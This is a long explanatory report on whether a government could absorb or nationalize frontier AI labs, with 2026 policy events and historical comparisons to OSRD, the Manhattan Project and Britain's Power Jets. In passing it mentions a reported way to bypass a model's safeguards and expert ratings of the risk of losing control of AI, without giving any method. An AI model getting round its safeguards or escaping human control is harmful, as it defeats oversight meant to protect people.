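# Could a Government Absorb Frontier AI Labs the Way Wartime Science Was Mobilized?

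## What it would mean for a government to absorb an AI lab

During the Second World War the United States government drew much of the country's academic and industrial research into war work, most famously through the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Since 2024 a number of researchers, officials and commentators have proposed or predicted something similar for frontier AI labs, the companies or divisions of companies that train the most capable AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, none of which is state-owned. The wartime record helps answer whether a government could bring these labs under its direction and get what it wanted from them, but the answer also depends on law, money and the way AI research works today.

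For some years the idea was discussed mainly by people who work on AI safety or write scenarios about it, but events in 2026 brought it into ordinary politics. On February 27 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, after a public quarrel over how the military could use the company's models. Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, interprets the move as an attempt to destroy the company. Anthropic then withheld a new model, Mythos, from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to selected organizations. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a lab that does this has "already conceded the central premise behind state control". That goes a bit far, since a drug company can hold back a risky product without inviting the state to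 run it, but the episode did raise the question of who decides whether to release a model. In June the White House set up a voluntary 30-day process for labs to give the government access to new models before release. The government also temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, over a reported way to bypass its safeguards.

Money came into it as well. Senior officials held preliminary talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares, and Senator Bernie Sanders called for the public to own half of the large AI companies, according to the reports that Adam Thierer collects in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Both labs filed in June to sell shares on the stock market. By August investors' doubts about the industry had grown enough for Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets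 Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, to plan for the labs' financial collapse. (The Sanders of that article is Nathan Sanders, no senator.)

### The parts of a frontier lab

Four things make up a frontier lab, and a government would have to get hold of each in a different way.

The researchers and engineers design the models, prepare the data and run the training. The company's files contain some of what they know, but probably leave out a good deal, such as which experiments failed and why, or what an unstable training run looks like an hour before it breaks down.

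A lab's staff produce model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Training starts with more or less random numbers and adjusts them over weeks or months of computation until the model's answers are good. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model. *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes them as billions of dollars of research compressed into a file that can fit on a thumb drive. The weights are therefore the easiest part of a lab to take, but also the part that goes out of date fastest. Schneier and Sanders point out that a model loses much of its value within months, when a newer one appears, so a government that took the weights but lost the staff would have a very good model only for a short time.

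Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity needed to train a model and to run it each time someone uses it. Labs depend on a handful of large cloud companies for much of this, so a government that took over a lab would not automatically get the machines the lab runs on. The Cairo Review notes that in the Fable 5 affair, Amazon's cloud division reportedly alerted officials to the problem.

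The last part is the business, which includes subscriptions, sales to companies that build the models into their own products, and contracts for chips and power. It is easy to overlook in a comparison with the Manhattan Project, which had no customers. A frontier lab's customers help pay for the next model, and they would notice if the state diverted the compute that serves them.

Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, so there are no separate DeepMind shares to buy. A government that wanted only the lab would have to separate it from a much larger company.

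The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, provides one official list of what a state might ask a lab for. It would require developers of the largest models to give the Energy Department, on request, a model's code, training data and weights, and details of its design and training. Developers could not release a model without complying, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day. The list covers most of what a lab stores on its computers, but not its staff, data centers or business.

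### A ladder of control

In this report, absorbing a lab means bringing its staff, models and computing under state direction, whether or not the state owns the company. Nationalization is narrower and means transferring the company or its assets into state ownership. The difference matters because a state can direct companies it does not own. China's government, for example, steers private AI companies through model registration, procurement and the allocation of compute, and The Cairo Review argues that it therefore has less need to seize them.

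The options range from an ordinary purchase to a state monopoly. In the table, the examples for the first three options are real, the example for the fifth is a proposal, and those for the fourth and sixth are invented.

| Rung | What the state gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Work it pays for, on terms the lab accepts | Anthropic supplies its model Claude for classified government work |
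| Compulsory order | A specified act, whether or not the lab agrees | In 2023 President Biden orders developers to report safety tests and large compute clusters |
| Shareholding | A claim on profits, and perhaps votes | The Trump administration takes a stake in the chipmaker Intel |
| Seizure | Operating control, usually for a time | Energy Department officials run a lab during a war while its shareholders keep their shares |
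| Ownership | The company or its assets, for good | OpenAI and Anthropic become government agencies, as Schneier and Sanders propose |
| State monopoly | Ownership, plus a ban on private rivals | Congress makes it a crime to train a frontier model outside a state lab |

Unlike an order, a contract leaves a lab the right to refuse. Anthropic sold Claude for classified work but ruled out using it for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. A supplier can set such limits, and the customer can buy from someone else. Under a compulsory order, the lab loses its veto over whatever the order covers, though its managers still run everything else.

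Shareholding is somewhat hard to place on the ladder. A small stake without votes gives the state money but little say, less than a single well-aimed order would. Shareholding ranks above orders because it lasts and covers the whole company, and a shareholder with most of the votes can replace the board. Even then, the state acts through the board, whereas in a seizure its officials instruct the staff directly.

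A researcher may not notice any difference between working in a lab the government has seized and working in one it owns. After a seizure, though, the original owners keep title to the company and expect to get it back. A state that owns a lab carries its losses and can merge it with another or close it. The top rung, a state monopoly, also affects every other lab. If the state merely owned OpenAI, Google DeepMind would go on competing with it, and a researcher who disliked working for the government could change employers. A monopoly would end both the competition and that choice, at least inside the country. The government would also have to deal with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

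Whether a government has absorbed a lab depends on how much of the lab's work it directs, rather than on any particular legal arrangement. A government that sets the goals for nearly all of a lab's work and pays for it has absorbed the lab by contract, even if it owns none of it. Holding a tenth of the shares without voting rights would not count as absorption. A yes or no answer to "should the state nationalize AI?" therefore tends to be uninformative, because two people can both say no while one favors far more state direction than the other.

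### The argument in seven premises

The comparison to the Manhattan Project supports a takeover only if seven premises are true. People who make the comparison rarely spell them out.

1. The wartime state absorbed private and academic research.
2. A government may lawfully do so now.
3. It can acquire what it needs at a bearable price.
4. The work would go at least as fast as it does in private hands.
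5. The researchers would stay.
6. Safety would hold or improve.
7. The conditions that made the 1940s effort work hold today.

If all seven are true, a government could absorb the frontier labs roughly as its predecessor mobilized science, and could expect a comparable result.

Some of the premises are weaker than others, and some depend on each other. Congress could change a law that forbids a takeover, within the limits of the Constitution, but there is no comparable remedy if the researchers resign. Their resignation would defeat the fifth premise and probably the fourth as well, since the people who left are the ones who would have done the work. The first premise, which is about history, is less secure than it may seem because it uses the word "absorbed". If the wartime state mostly signed contracts with universities and firms, it is a precedent only for the bottom of the ladder.

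The answer also depends largely on how much control the government takes. There is little doubt that a government may lawfully buy services from an AI company at a price it can afford, or that most researchers would stay if it did. Those premises seem much less certain for a state monopoly, so an argument that establishes them only for contracts does not support government ownership.

### Who argues for it and who against

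The best-known forecast comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 manifesto, *Situational Awareness*, set off much of the public discussion. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. He thought no startup could handle the next stage, superintelligence, which means systems far more capable than people at everything. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the forecasts in May 2026 and found that the labs had not merged and that the government had not invoked the Defense Production Act for such a project. That 1950 law lets the president put government orders first and direct some industrial resources. The prediction is still open because its deadline has not passed.

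Later in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*, which examines how such a project might work. They concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, and that a national project would need new, secure data centers from the start. Most of the energy, defense and security specialists they asked, including some inside the government, doubted that the government could run such a project day to day. Harris and Harris therefore favor a public-private partnership, much closer to a contract than to ownership, in which a department, probably Energy, supervises at a high level and oversees security and control.

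Nationalization has appeared in Senate legislative text, but only as one option for a federal program to develop. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would set up a testing program in the Energy Department. One of the program's eight tasks is to develop options for oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, contains a program of the same name in the same department, and The Cairo Review quotes the same phrase from it. Her staff's summary, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), omits the phrase and mentions only testing and the collection of data on dangerous incidents. The Foundation for American Innovation opposes the draft partly on security grounds. It counts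 159 successful intrusions into the Energy Department's systems between 2010 and 2014, and argues that a government copy of the model weights would give foreign spies one more place to steal them from.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the state to take the companies outright. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), a column published on October 30, he called AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot stay in the hands of a few oligarchs. Many readers thought he was proposing a bailout, so three days later he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing and that the government can use the Defense Production Act to take the companies. Refusing to pay avoids the problem of setting a price, but it makes the plan depend entirely on the law, and the Constitution requires the state to pay just compensation when it takes private property.

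Schneier and Sanders reach public ownership from nearly the opposite starting point. They think the leading models are close to interchangeable, that cheap rivals may make them unprofitable, and that artificial general intelligence is a fanciful goal. If the market gives up on OpenAI and Anthropic, they want Congress to split each company into a model developer, run something like a national laboratory, and a data center operator, run like a water or power utility. Salaries would fall to civil service levels, and anyone unhappy with that could leave. Since they want less training and less competition, the fourth premise hardly matters to them. The fifth does matter, because by their own account the talented staff are much of what makes the labs worth saving, but they seem rather relaxed about it.

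Thierer rejects all of this, including the milder forms. In the R Street Institute article, he argues that equity stakes and profit-sharing deals rest on the same mistake as outright ownership, because officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches deserve support, a choice that competition now makes. He would address the risks and the wealth through broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. He mainly disputes the fourth premise. Someone who believes that a private race to superintelligence could end in catastrophe may accept everything he says about innovation and still want the state to step in.

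Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, oppose a national project despite their alarm about AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards human extinction as a likely result of the present course. They compare a US government project with light regulation of private labs and rate the danger of losing control of the AI as high in both cases. They judge the government project better on misuse, because fewer people would get hold of dangerous models, but worse on the risk of war and the risk that someone uses the technology to entrench a bad regime. Although alarm about AI often accompanies support for a state takeover, Barnett and Scher instead want governments to build the means to halt frontier development internationally.

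The Cairo Review article predicts that the American labs will stay in private hands while the government gains more influence over them, a process often called soft nationalization. It treats a formal takeover as a crisis measure and names four developments that could make one more likely: a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold of danger, a major advance that officials learn of too late, military dependence on the labs' models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

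## How wartime science was mobilized by contract

The wartime US government mostly bought research from the people already doing it. People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI often assume instead that the government took the research over. Under the actual arrangement, known as mobilization by contract, officials chose the problems and paid the costs, while universities and companies kept their staff and did the work. Whether the state "absorbed" private and academic research therefore depends on what the contracts said and how free anyone was to refuse one.

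### From a one-page proposal to an agency

Before the Second World War, the federal government funded very little outside research except in agriculture. Foundations and industry funded most academic science, and many academics preferred this because they feared that the government would direct any research it paid for. During the First World War, the government had built its own laboratories and put scientists under military command. James Conant, the president of Harvard, expected it to do so again, but Vannevar Bush told him it would not. Bush, an engineer and former vice president of MIT, headed the Carnegie Institution, a private research organization. He wanted the government to contract with the universities and industrial laboratories where the scientists already worked.

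Bush took a one-page proposal to President Roosevelt on June 12, 1940, as German armies were overrunning France, and Roosevelt approved it. The National Defense Research Committee was established on June 27 with eight members and no other staff. The members were Bush; Conant; Karl Compton, the president of MIT; Frank Jewett, who headed both Bell Labs and the National Academy of Sciences; the Caltech physicist Richard Tolman; the commissioner of patents; and one representative each from the Army and the Navy. At their first meeting, on July 2, they decided to contract research out rather than do it themselves. The economists Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, call this a radical move for its time, because earlier attempts at large-scale public funding had stalled over how to give scientists the autonomy they wanted while keeping them accountable to taxpayers.

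The committee awarded more than 200 contracts in its first year, but it could pay only for research, not for turning the results into usable weapons, and it had no responsibility for medicine. On June 28, 1941, Roosevelt fixed both problems with an executive order that created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Bush became its director, with direct access to the president and money from Congress. The original committee continued within OSRD, alongside a new committee for medical research.

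By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, OSRD research already involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists, as identified by a standard directory of scientists.

### How a problem became a contract

OSRD had divisions for subjects such as radar, explosives and optics, and within them smaller sections where civilian specialists met military officers. Most projects began in these sections. If naval officers wanted a way to spot a surfaced submarine at night, for example, the section would work out how to attempt it, which laboratories could do the work, how long they would need and what it would cost. The committee voted on such proposals every week and sent them to Bush, who made the final decision. The business office could mail a letter of intent the next day, and contractors nearly always started work on the basis of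 that letter, weeks or months before anyone signed a contract.

The committee surveyed academic laboratories in the summer of 1940 to identify potential contractors, and put the results in a directory that insiders called the Bible. The committee preferred contractors that needed few new people or buildings because it cared more about speed than about price or distributing the money widely.

Under a simple contract, the contractor agreed to investigate a stated problem and report the findings by a certain date, often six months away. Both sides understood informally that good progress would bring an extension. Researchers chose their own methods. The government paid for effort rather than for a particular device, which made sense when nobody could yet say what the device would look like. In medicine, laboratories proposed the research themselves, and more than thirty expert committees graded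 the proposals.

The largest project grew out of a British visit in the fall of 1940, when a delegation led by Sir Henry Tizard brought over the cavity magnetron, which could generate microwaves strong enough for accurate radar. Bush's committee chose MIT as the site for a radar laboratory, partly because a few microwave specialists already worked there and more would come, and because the sea and an airport were close by for testing. The committee named it the Radiation Laboratory to disguise its purpose. Work started on November 10, several months before the contract was final, with about 20 scientists under Lee DuBridge, a physicist from the University of Rochester. By January they were testing radar sets on the roofs of MIT.

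The Radiation Laboratory eventually had nearly 4,000 people and supported work on more than 100 radar systems. It made some sets itself in emergencies but left most of the manufacturing to companies such as General Electric and Westinghouse. The planners had expected the scientists to simply hand over a working model, but the companies had to send engineers to MIT to learn how each device worked, and the laboratory's researchers had to follow it through to the production line. Some of the knowledge was evidently hard to write down, as it probably is in an AI lab.

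### Costs, patents and payrolls

OSRD's rule was that a contractor should neither gain nor lose money. It repaid salaries, materials and other direct expenses, plus an amount for overhead, meaning the heating, buildings and administration that projects shared. At first, according to Gross and Sampat's *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (2020), the overhead payment was 50 percent of labor costs for universities and 100 percent for companies. A university that paid $100,000 in salaries could claim another $50,000 for overhead. OSRD later lowered the rate for universities with many contracts and repaid companies' actual overhead if they could document it in their accounts. Even so, a postwar review of the largest contractors found that about half had received too much for overhead and a tenth too little.

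Patents caused more trouble than money did. The first contracts gave the government sole power to decide who would own an invention and who could use it, on the principle that the public should own what it had paid for. Several companies refused to sign. They were lending their best people at cost, often to work on problems close to their own business, and the clause could have let the government deny them the use of an invention while licensing it to a competitor. After long negotiations, the committee agreed to a new "long form" clause that gave a contractor the first right to patent its inventions and gave the government a permanent free license for military and national defense purposes. The committee had wanted the license to cover all government uses, but the companies refused.

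The original "short form" clause stayed in use where the government supplied much of the equipment and staff, as in radar at MIT and rocketry at Caltech. It also stayed in use in medicine, where scientists disapproved of patents. Contracts on atomic fission began with the long form. Once a bomb looked possible, Roosevelt told Bush to arrange for the government to hold title, and every contractor agreed to switch to the short form, in effect retroactively.

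The dispute has a fairly direct counterpart in AI, with model weights in place of patents. Under a long-form contract, a lab would keep its weights and let the government run the model for defense, while under a short-form contract the government would own the weights. The wartime companies had enough bargaining power to get long-form contracts for most of their work, but in the one field with the highest stakes they gave up title to their patents when asked.

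The scientists remained employees of universities and companies. OSRD never had more than about 1,500 people, of whom 850 were full-time and paid, while tens of thousands worked on its projects elsewhere. By mid-1946 it had spent about $536 million, or more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars. Gross and Sampat count more than 2,200 contracts in some of their work and more than 2,500 in the rest.

Much of the money went to a few institutions, some with ties to the original committee. MIT received 23 percent of OSRD's research spending, Caltech nearly 17 percent and Harvard 6 percent, and each had a president or professor on that committee. The largest industrial contractor, Western Electric, belonged to the same telephone company as Jewett's Bell Labs. Choosing these contractors may have been right if speed mattered most, and the committee expected criticism for it. A government that wanted competent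 people to run an AI program would have the same problem, because many of those people work for the labs or used to.

Companies sometimes took part without receiving any research money. Late in 1941 OSRD's medical committee brought together Merck, Pfizer and two other drugmakers to discuss mass-producing penicillin from mold. The companies were reluctant at first, partly because they feared the mold would contaminate their other products. OSRD gave them progress reports from a government laboratory and helped them get equipment and antitrust waivers. The companies paid for their own development work. Together with firms that joined later, they also paid for nearly three quarters of the $30 million spent on plants. The government was the main buyer and paid cost plus a margin, which reduced the companies' risk. Monthly output reached almost 650 billion units by June 1945, enough to treat about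 650,000 patients.

All of this was voluntary, but the country was drafting more than ten million men. One OSRD office handled draft deferments for the agency's staff and its contractors' employees, and a young physicist who left a radar project could not count on keeping his deferment. Other agencies rationed materials. A university or company could turn OSRD down, as some did over patents, but its alternatives were worse than they would have been in peacetime.

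### The Army's bomb project

The Manhattan Project began as a set of OSRD contracts. Bush's committee inherited a small group studying uranium, and two of its members doubted that the subject deserved scarce physicists during a war. By 1942 OSRD was paying for work on five ways to make bomb material at once, because nobody knew which would succeed. It wrote more than 100 fission contracts with nearly 50 contractors, worth a total of $19 million. On May 1, 1943, it handed them to the Army Corps of Engineers, which was already building plants under Brigadier General Leslie Groves. Gross and Sampat (2023) complain in *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects* that people who remember the bomb forget the agency that started it, which also ran dozens of other programs.

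Groves had much more control than Bush did. The Army chose the sites, set the goals, paid for everything and imposed secrecy rules that applied even at home. The project cost nearly four times as much as OSRD's entire program. Even so, private organizations built and ran most of it. In the arrangement now called government-owned, contractor-operated, the state owns the site and equipment, and a university or company runs it and employs the staff.

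| Site | Purpose | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and assembling the bomb | University of California |
| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium | DuPont |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee, electromagnetic plant | Separating uranium with magnets | Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee, gaseous diffusion plant | Separating uranium by forcing a gas through fine barriers | Union Carbide, through a subsidiary |

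At Los Alamos, the Army owned the land and buildings and guarded the gates. The University of California hired the scientists, paid them and bought their supplies, although few of its administrators knew what the laboratory was for. J. Robert Oppenheimer, a physicist from the university's Berkeley campus, directed the research. The Army originally planned to put the scientists in uniform, but they stayed civilians.

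DuPont took on the plutonium works under an unusual contract. When Groves asked the company in late 1942 to design, build and run the works, its executives hesitated. They knew chemistry and large plants but not nuclear physics, and a Senate inquiry into arms makers in the 1930s had helped give DuPont a reputation for profiting from the First World War. To rule out that charge, they agreed to have the government repay all of DuPont's costs and pay a fee of one dollar, since a contract of this kind had to include a fee. The company also gave up any claim to patents from the work and planned to leave the field after the war. In return, the government took on the financial risk, including claims for damage.

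DuPont took a fee of one dollar, while the other operators took ordinary fees. But DuPont was also protected against losses, which was worth a great deal to a company about to build the world's first large reactors. Its engineers kept enough authority to insist on a reactor design with more margin than the physicists thought necessary. When DuPont left Hanford as planned in 1946, the government still had the site and the plant but needed another company to run them, and General Electric took over.

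Compulsion played a part in acquiring land, but the Army did not take over DuPont or Eastman Kodak. It took farms and whole small communities at Oak Ridge and Hanford, often paid the owners less than they thought fair, and made them leave within weeks or months.

### Senator Kilgore's alternative

In 1942 Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, introduced S. 2721, a bill to set up an Office of Technological Mobilization. He thought OSRD favored a handful of elite universities and large companies, left much of the country's talent idle and gave away rights to inventions that taxpayers had paid for. Historians generally describe the proposed office as having power to draft technical staff and facilities and to make patent owners license their inventions. That would have put it several rungs above OSRD on the ladder of control. Kilgore chaired the hearings, which fill the three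 volumes of the Senate Committee on Military Affairs' *Technological mobilization* (1942).

The bill's support came from institutions that OSRD had largely passed over. Time magazine reported that 73 engineering colleges had formed an association to get into war research, and that its council endorsed the bill. OSRD's leaders, the armed services and organized industry opposed it. Jewett was especially hostile because he saw the bill as a way to put science under political control.

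Kilgore tried again in 1943 with S. 702, a bill "to mobilize the scientific and technical resources of the nation" through an Office of Scientific and Technical Mobilization. Representative Wright Patman introduced a companion bill in the House that March. By 1944 the hearings, printed as the Senate Committee on Military Affairs' *Scientific and technical mobilization*, ran to 16 parts. Bush replied at length in a letter to Kilgore, which an engineering journal published as *A letter on the Kilgore bill from Vannevar Bush* (1944). Besides wartime powers, the two men disagreed about how to allocate public research money. As Gross and Sampat recount in *Crisis Innovation* (2022), Bush wanted scientists to decide which research deserved funding and the money to go to the best work, wherever it was. Kilgore and his allies wanted to spread the money more widely and give politicians and ordinary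 citizens a say.

Neither bill became law, most likely because OSRD already existed and worked. Supporters of stronger powers therefore had to argue from fairness and unused talent rather than from failure. The bills' opponents also ran the laboratories and agencies that a new office would have depended on, and the president listened to them. When Roosevelt wrote to Bush near the end of the war to ask what peacetime science could learn from OSRD, Bush and other advisers had drafted the letter themselves, partly to head off Kilgore's proposals for peacetime funding. Kilgore had also turned to peacetime science. His subcommittee's report in the Senate Committee on Military Affairs' *National Science Foundation* (1946) argues for public support of basic science, scholarships and medical research, rather than for the power to draft laboratories.

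The defeat of the bills matters more to the argument about AI than their exact wording. Congress declined to give a civilian agency general powers over research even during a world war, with a popular president and the draft in force.

### What the contracts did for invention

OSRD closed after the war, but the effects of its contracts lasted for decades. To measure these effects in *America, Jump-started*, Gross and Sampat (2020; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2023) collected every OSRD contract from the National Archives and matched the resulting inventions to the full record of US patents. They divided the country into clusters, each made up of one county and one technology, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where the Radiation Laboratory was. For each cluster, they calculated the share of 1940s patents that came from OSRD research, then compared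 patenting from 1930 to 1970 in clusters with high and low shares.

Before the war the two groups followed similar trends, which makes it less likely that OSRD simply picked places that were about to boom anyway. But by 1970 the clusters with the most OSRD research were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with none. Electronics patenting in Middlesex rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back almost to its old level, and by 1960 was ten times the prewar rate. New companies and jobs in related industries followed the same pattern.

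Gross and Sampat think the growth continued after the wartime money stopped because research attracted more research, as new companies formed or moved in and inventors learned from others nearby. They found that neither later federal research spending in the same places nor the wartime contractors and inventors accounted for the growth. They also found that by 1970, US patenting in the technologies that OSRD had funded most heavily had grown over 50 percent more than foreign patenting in the same fields.

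This is good evidence that a short burst of public contracts can change where and what a country invents. It is much weaker evidence about how to organize a takeover, because nearly all the research in the data was done under contract. Kilgore's office never drafted the laboratories, so the patents cannot show whether contracts worked better than seizure or ownership would have. They also don't directly measure how good the radar was or how soon it arrived.

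Patent counts also leave out some of the most important work. The natural penicillin program saved many lives but produced few patents. From 1940 the Patent Office could order applicants to keep their inventions secret, and at the height of the war it issued these orders for more than half of applications in some sensitive fields and as many as 90 percent in a few. According to Gross and Sampat, companies that received such orders and did not supply the government turned away from patenting in those fields. Patent counts would therefore tend to understate the research there. Frontier AI labs would be even harder to assess this way because they keep much of their knowledge secret.

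### When the model applies

In their study of the crisis innovation model, Gross and Sampat ask whether OSRD offers a pattern for present-day problems. They use its records and participants' accounts, and compare the radar, fission, penicillin and malaria drug programs. They warn that the participants, who included Bush and Conant, had reasons to make the agency look good. Because they have nothing to compare OSRD to, they cannot say for certain which of its features mattered.

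They argue that the approach suits urgent problems, especially when there are many of them and one body can coordinate the work. It helps if the government is the final buyer and controls how people use the result, as the military did with radar. Climate change fits poorly because millions of households and companies have to adopt the solutions. OSRD also had some luck, since the American economy was working, the country had more than a year to prepare, and scientists had done much of the basic research before the war. The research community was also small enough for Bush and his friends to know who was good.

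AI only partly matches this description. A program to protect military networks with AI would have one buyer and a fairly clear purpose. A general-purpose model that companies build into thousands of products would have many buyers, and a contract could hardly specify its purpose in advance. But a few labs do most of the frontier work, so an official in Vannevar Bush's role could easily identify them.

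### What the state took in

The wartime government absorbed research in the sense of directing it, and did so on a very large scale. For several years it decided what most leading American physicists worked on. It also acquired sites, plants and, in fission and radar, the rights to many of the inventions.

The wartime government mostly did not absorb companies or take over existing laboratories whole. DuPont built and ran Hanford, one of the most important plants of the war, and remained a private chemical company with other products. The Radiation Laboratory, Los Alamos and Hanford were all new, and they drew their people from universities and companies that kept operating without them. The closest equivalent today would be a new AI laboratory on a government site, run by a contractor and staffed with researchers on leave from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

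A government contract for the main work of OpenAI or Anthropic would absorb nearly the whole company, because each lab puts most of its staff and compute into training and running a small number of models. It would take up more of the company than any contract DuPont signed, since plutonium was one of DuPont's many jobs.

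## When states took over firms and researchers outright

Governments sometimes went beyond contracts and took over companies or forced researchers to work for them. The closest match to a frontier lab is Power Jets, the small company that built Britain's first jet engine. Britain nationalized it in 1944, and two years later most of its original engineers resigned.

### Power Jets

Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, founded Power Jets in January 1936 with two former RAF pilots and £2,000 from an investment firm. His first engine ran in April 1937. The company was short of money from the start, and once the project came under the Official Secrets Act, it could hardly tell investors what it was making. According to *Power Jets a brief resumé*, a timeline on a website about Whittle, the company had 25 employees in January 1940 and 144 a year later. Its engine powered the first British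 jet flight on May 15, 1941. By then the state had been paying all the company's expenses for nearly two years.

The Ministry of Aircraft Production wanted an established manufacturer to mass-produce the engine and gave much of that work to the carmaker Rover. Power Jets and Rover then fought over who controlled the design. Nahum (2002), in *World War to Cold War*, a thesis based largely on ministry and company papers, describes officials who gave Whittle wide latitude at first but had lost patience by late 1942. Whittle had two nervous breakdowns. The ministry suggested that Rolls-Royce absorb Power Jets, but it could not force one private company to sell itself to another, and the two companies could not agree on a price. Early in 1943 Rolls-Royce took over Rover's jet work instead and soon made the engine reliable.

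This left the ministry paying for a research company it did not control. The state had spent about £1.3 million on Power Jets, more than sixty times what private investors had put in. Stafford Cripps, the minister, also wanted a national research center for jet engines. In April 1943, Whittle had proposed that the government nationalize the whole jet industry, arguing that only the Power Jets shareholders had risked their own money. Cripps decided to nationalize only Power Jets.

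Cripps had a strong bargaining position because the government owned the company's factory. He told the House of Commons in April 1944 that he could either take the factory back, which would leave the company idle until the end of the war, or buy the company (Hansard, 1944). Privately, he had also threatened to move the workers to a new government company, leaving Power Jets with little but its patents. The Treasury at first refused to pay more than £100,000, and the ministry rejected arbitration. The shareholders eventually accepted £135,563 10s., according to Grace's Guide. Investors who had put in cash or services got back about three times their stake. Whittle gave up his shares for nothing, though a royal commission awarded him £100,000 in 1948. When an MP asked whether the government would treat bigger companies' inventions the same way, Cripps answered, "This is not a policy; it is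 a specific case" (Hansard, 1944).

Legally, Britain bought Power Jets, but it could set the terms because it owned the company's building, was its only customer and could direct labor in wartime. The US government lacks that leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic, which have other customers and get their compute from private companies. It would gain leverage if the labs moved their training into secure, government-built data centers, which is roughly what a national AI project would involve.

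The new state company, Power Jets (Research and Development) Ltd, started on April 28, 1944, and did well for a while. Cripps gave it a strong board and merged the government's own jet researchers at Farnborough into it. Some of them resented the merger as much as Whittle's people resented losing their company. The staff grew from 1,086 to 1,327 in the first year. But Whittle still wanted to design complete engines and build them in small batches, and Rolls-Royce and de Havilland would not take designs from a state competitor and threatened to stop cooperating.

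The government sided with industry. Whittle resigned on January 22, 1946. In April the responsible minister, John Wilmot, told the Commons that the company would become a government research establishment and leave making engines to private firms. Hansard (1946) records that an MP asked about 16 engineers who had resigned and suggested that they did not want to be "bossed about by non-technical civil servants". In the Evening Star's *More Resignations* (1946), one of the 16 explained that four more engineers and four draftsmen had left after an official announcement that this was an appropriate time to leave for anyone unwilling to become a civil servant. The Whittle timeline dates the 16 resignations to January, but the newspaper reports and the question in Parliament all come from April. The company became the National Gas Turbine Establishment on July 1.

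The engineers resigned only partly because they disliked the civil service. Shepherd, in *Whittle's Team Leave Jet Engine Industry* (1946), reported that they had concluded they would never get to make engines to their own designs. They had worked for a state-owned company for almost two years before they quit, but this is weak evidence that they cared less about ownership than about the work, because wartime labor controls made it hard to leave sooner. Key staff began to go in October 1945, within weeks of the war's end. The 24 people who resigned in the spring were about 2 percent of the staff, but they included most of the team that had made the first engines work.

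The loss of Whittle's team did little harm to Britain's jet industry. In October 1944 Rolls-Royce had run a new engine, the Nene, then the most powerful jet engine in the world. The companies had shared their results through a joint committee since 1941, so others already knew much of what Whittle's team knew. Whittle's supporters blamed officials for giving him too little support and withdrawing it too soon. Nahum argues almost the reverse, that the ministry indulged him for too long and should have brought in the big engine companies earlier. Either way, Britain could manage without the team because it had Rolls-Royce and de Havilland. If the US government took over one AI lab and drove out its founders, it could still turn to the other labs, but not if it had merged them all.

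Power Jets was an exception even in wartime Britain, which nationalized only two other companies, the aircraft maker Short Brothers and an instrument maker, S. G. Brown. Short Brothers was poorly managed and produced too few aircraft. *Government and Industry*, a chapter of the British official history of war production, describes its takeover in March 1943 as the only time the ministry used its emergency powers to set aside a board of directors. Output apparently improved, and in May 1944 an MP cited the increase and asked Cripps to take over the rest of the aircraft industry. Cripps said no (Hansard, 1944). Britain far more often used the "agency factory", its version of the government-owned, contractor-operated plant. The supply departments had 265 of these in March 1945.

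### Radio and telephones in the First World War

The United States had taken over entire communications networks a generation earlier. On April 6, 1917, the day the country entered the First World War, President Wilson ordered the takeover of radio stations under a 1912 radio law, and the Navy took control the next day. It added more than fifty commercial stations to its own network, closed the rest and made amateurs seal their equipment. According to *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013), the takeover had one clear benefit. Several companies held patents that kept the others from making good radio equipment, and they had not managed to solve this problem among themselves. The Navy got around it by protecting manufacturers from infringement claims.

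The Navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, wanted to keep radio under Navy control permanently. During the war the Navy bought the stations of one large company and most of the coastal stations of another, American Marconi, without asking Congress. *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly* (Howeth, 1963), part of a history of naval communications, reports that the purchases angered the House committee considering Daniels's bill for a Navy monopoly. The committee unanimously shelved the bill on January 16, 1919, and Wilson later set March 1, 1920, for the return of the stations. Since the Navy did not want the British-linked Marconi company back in charge, it encouraged General Electric to form a new American company, RCA, which acquired American Marconi's assets and became a private monopoly with the government's approval.

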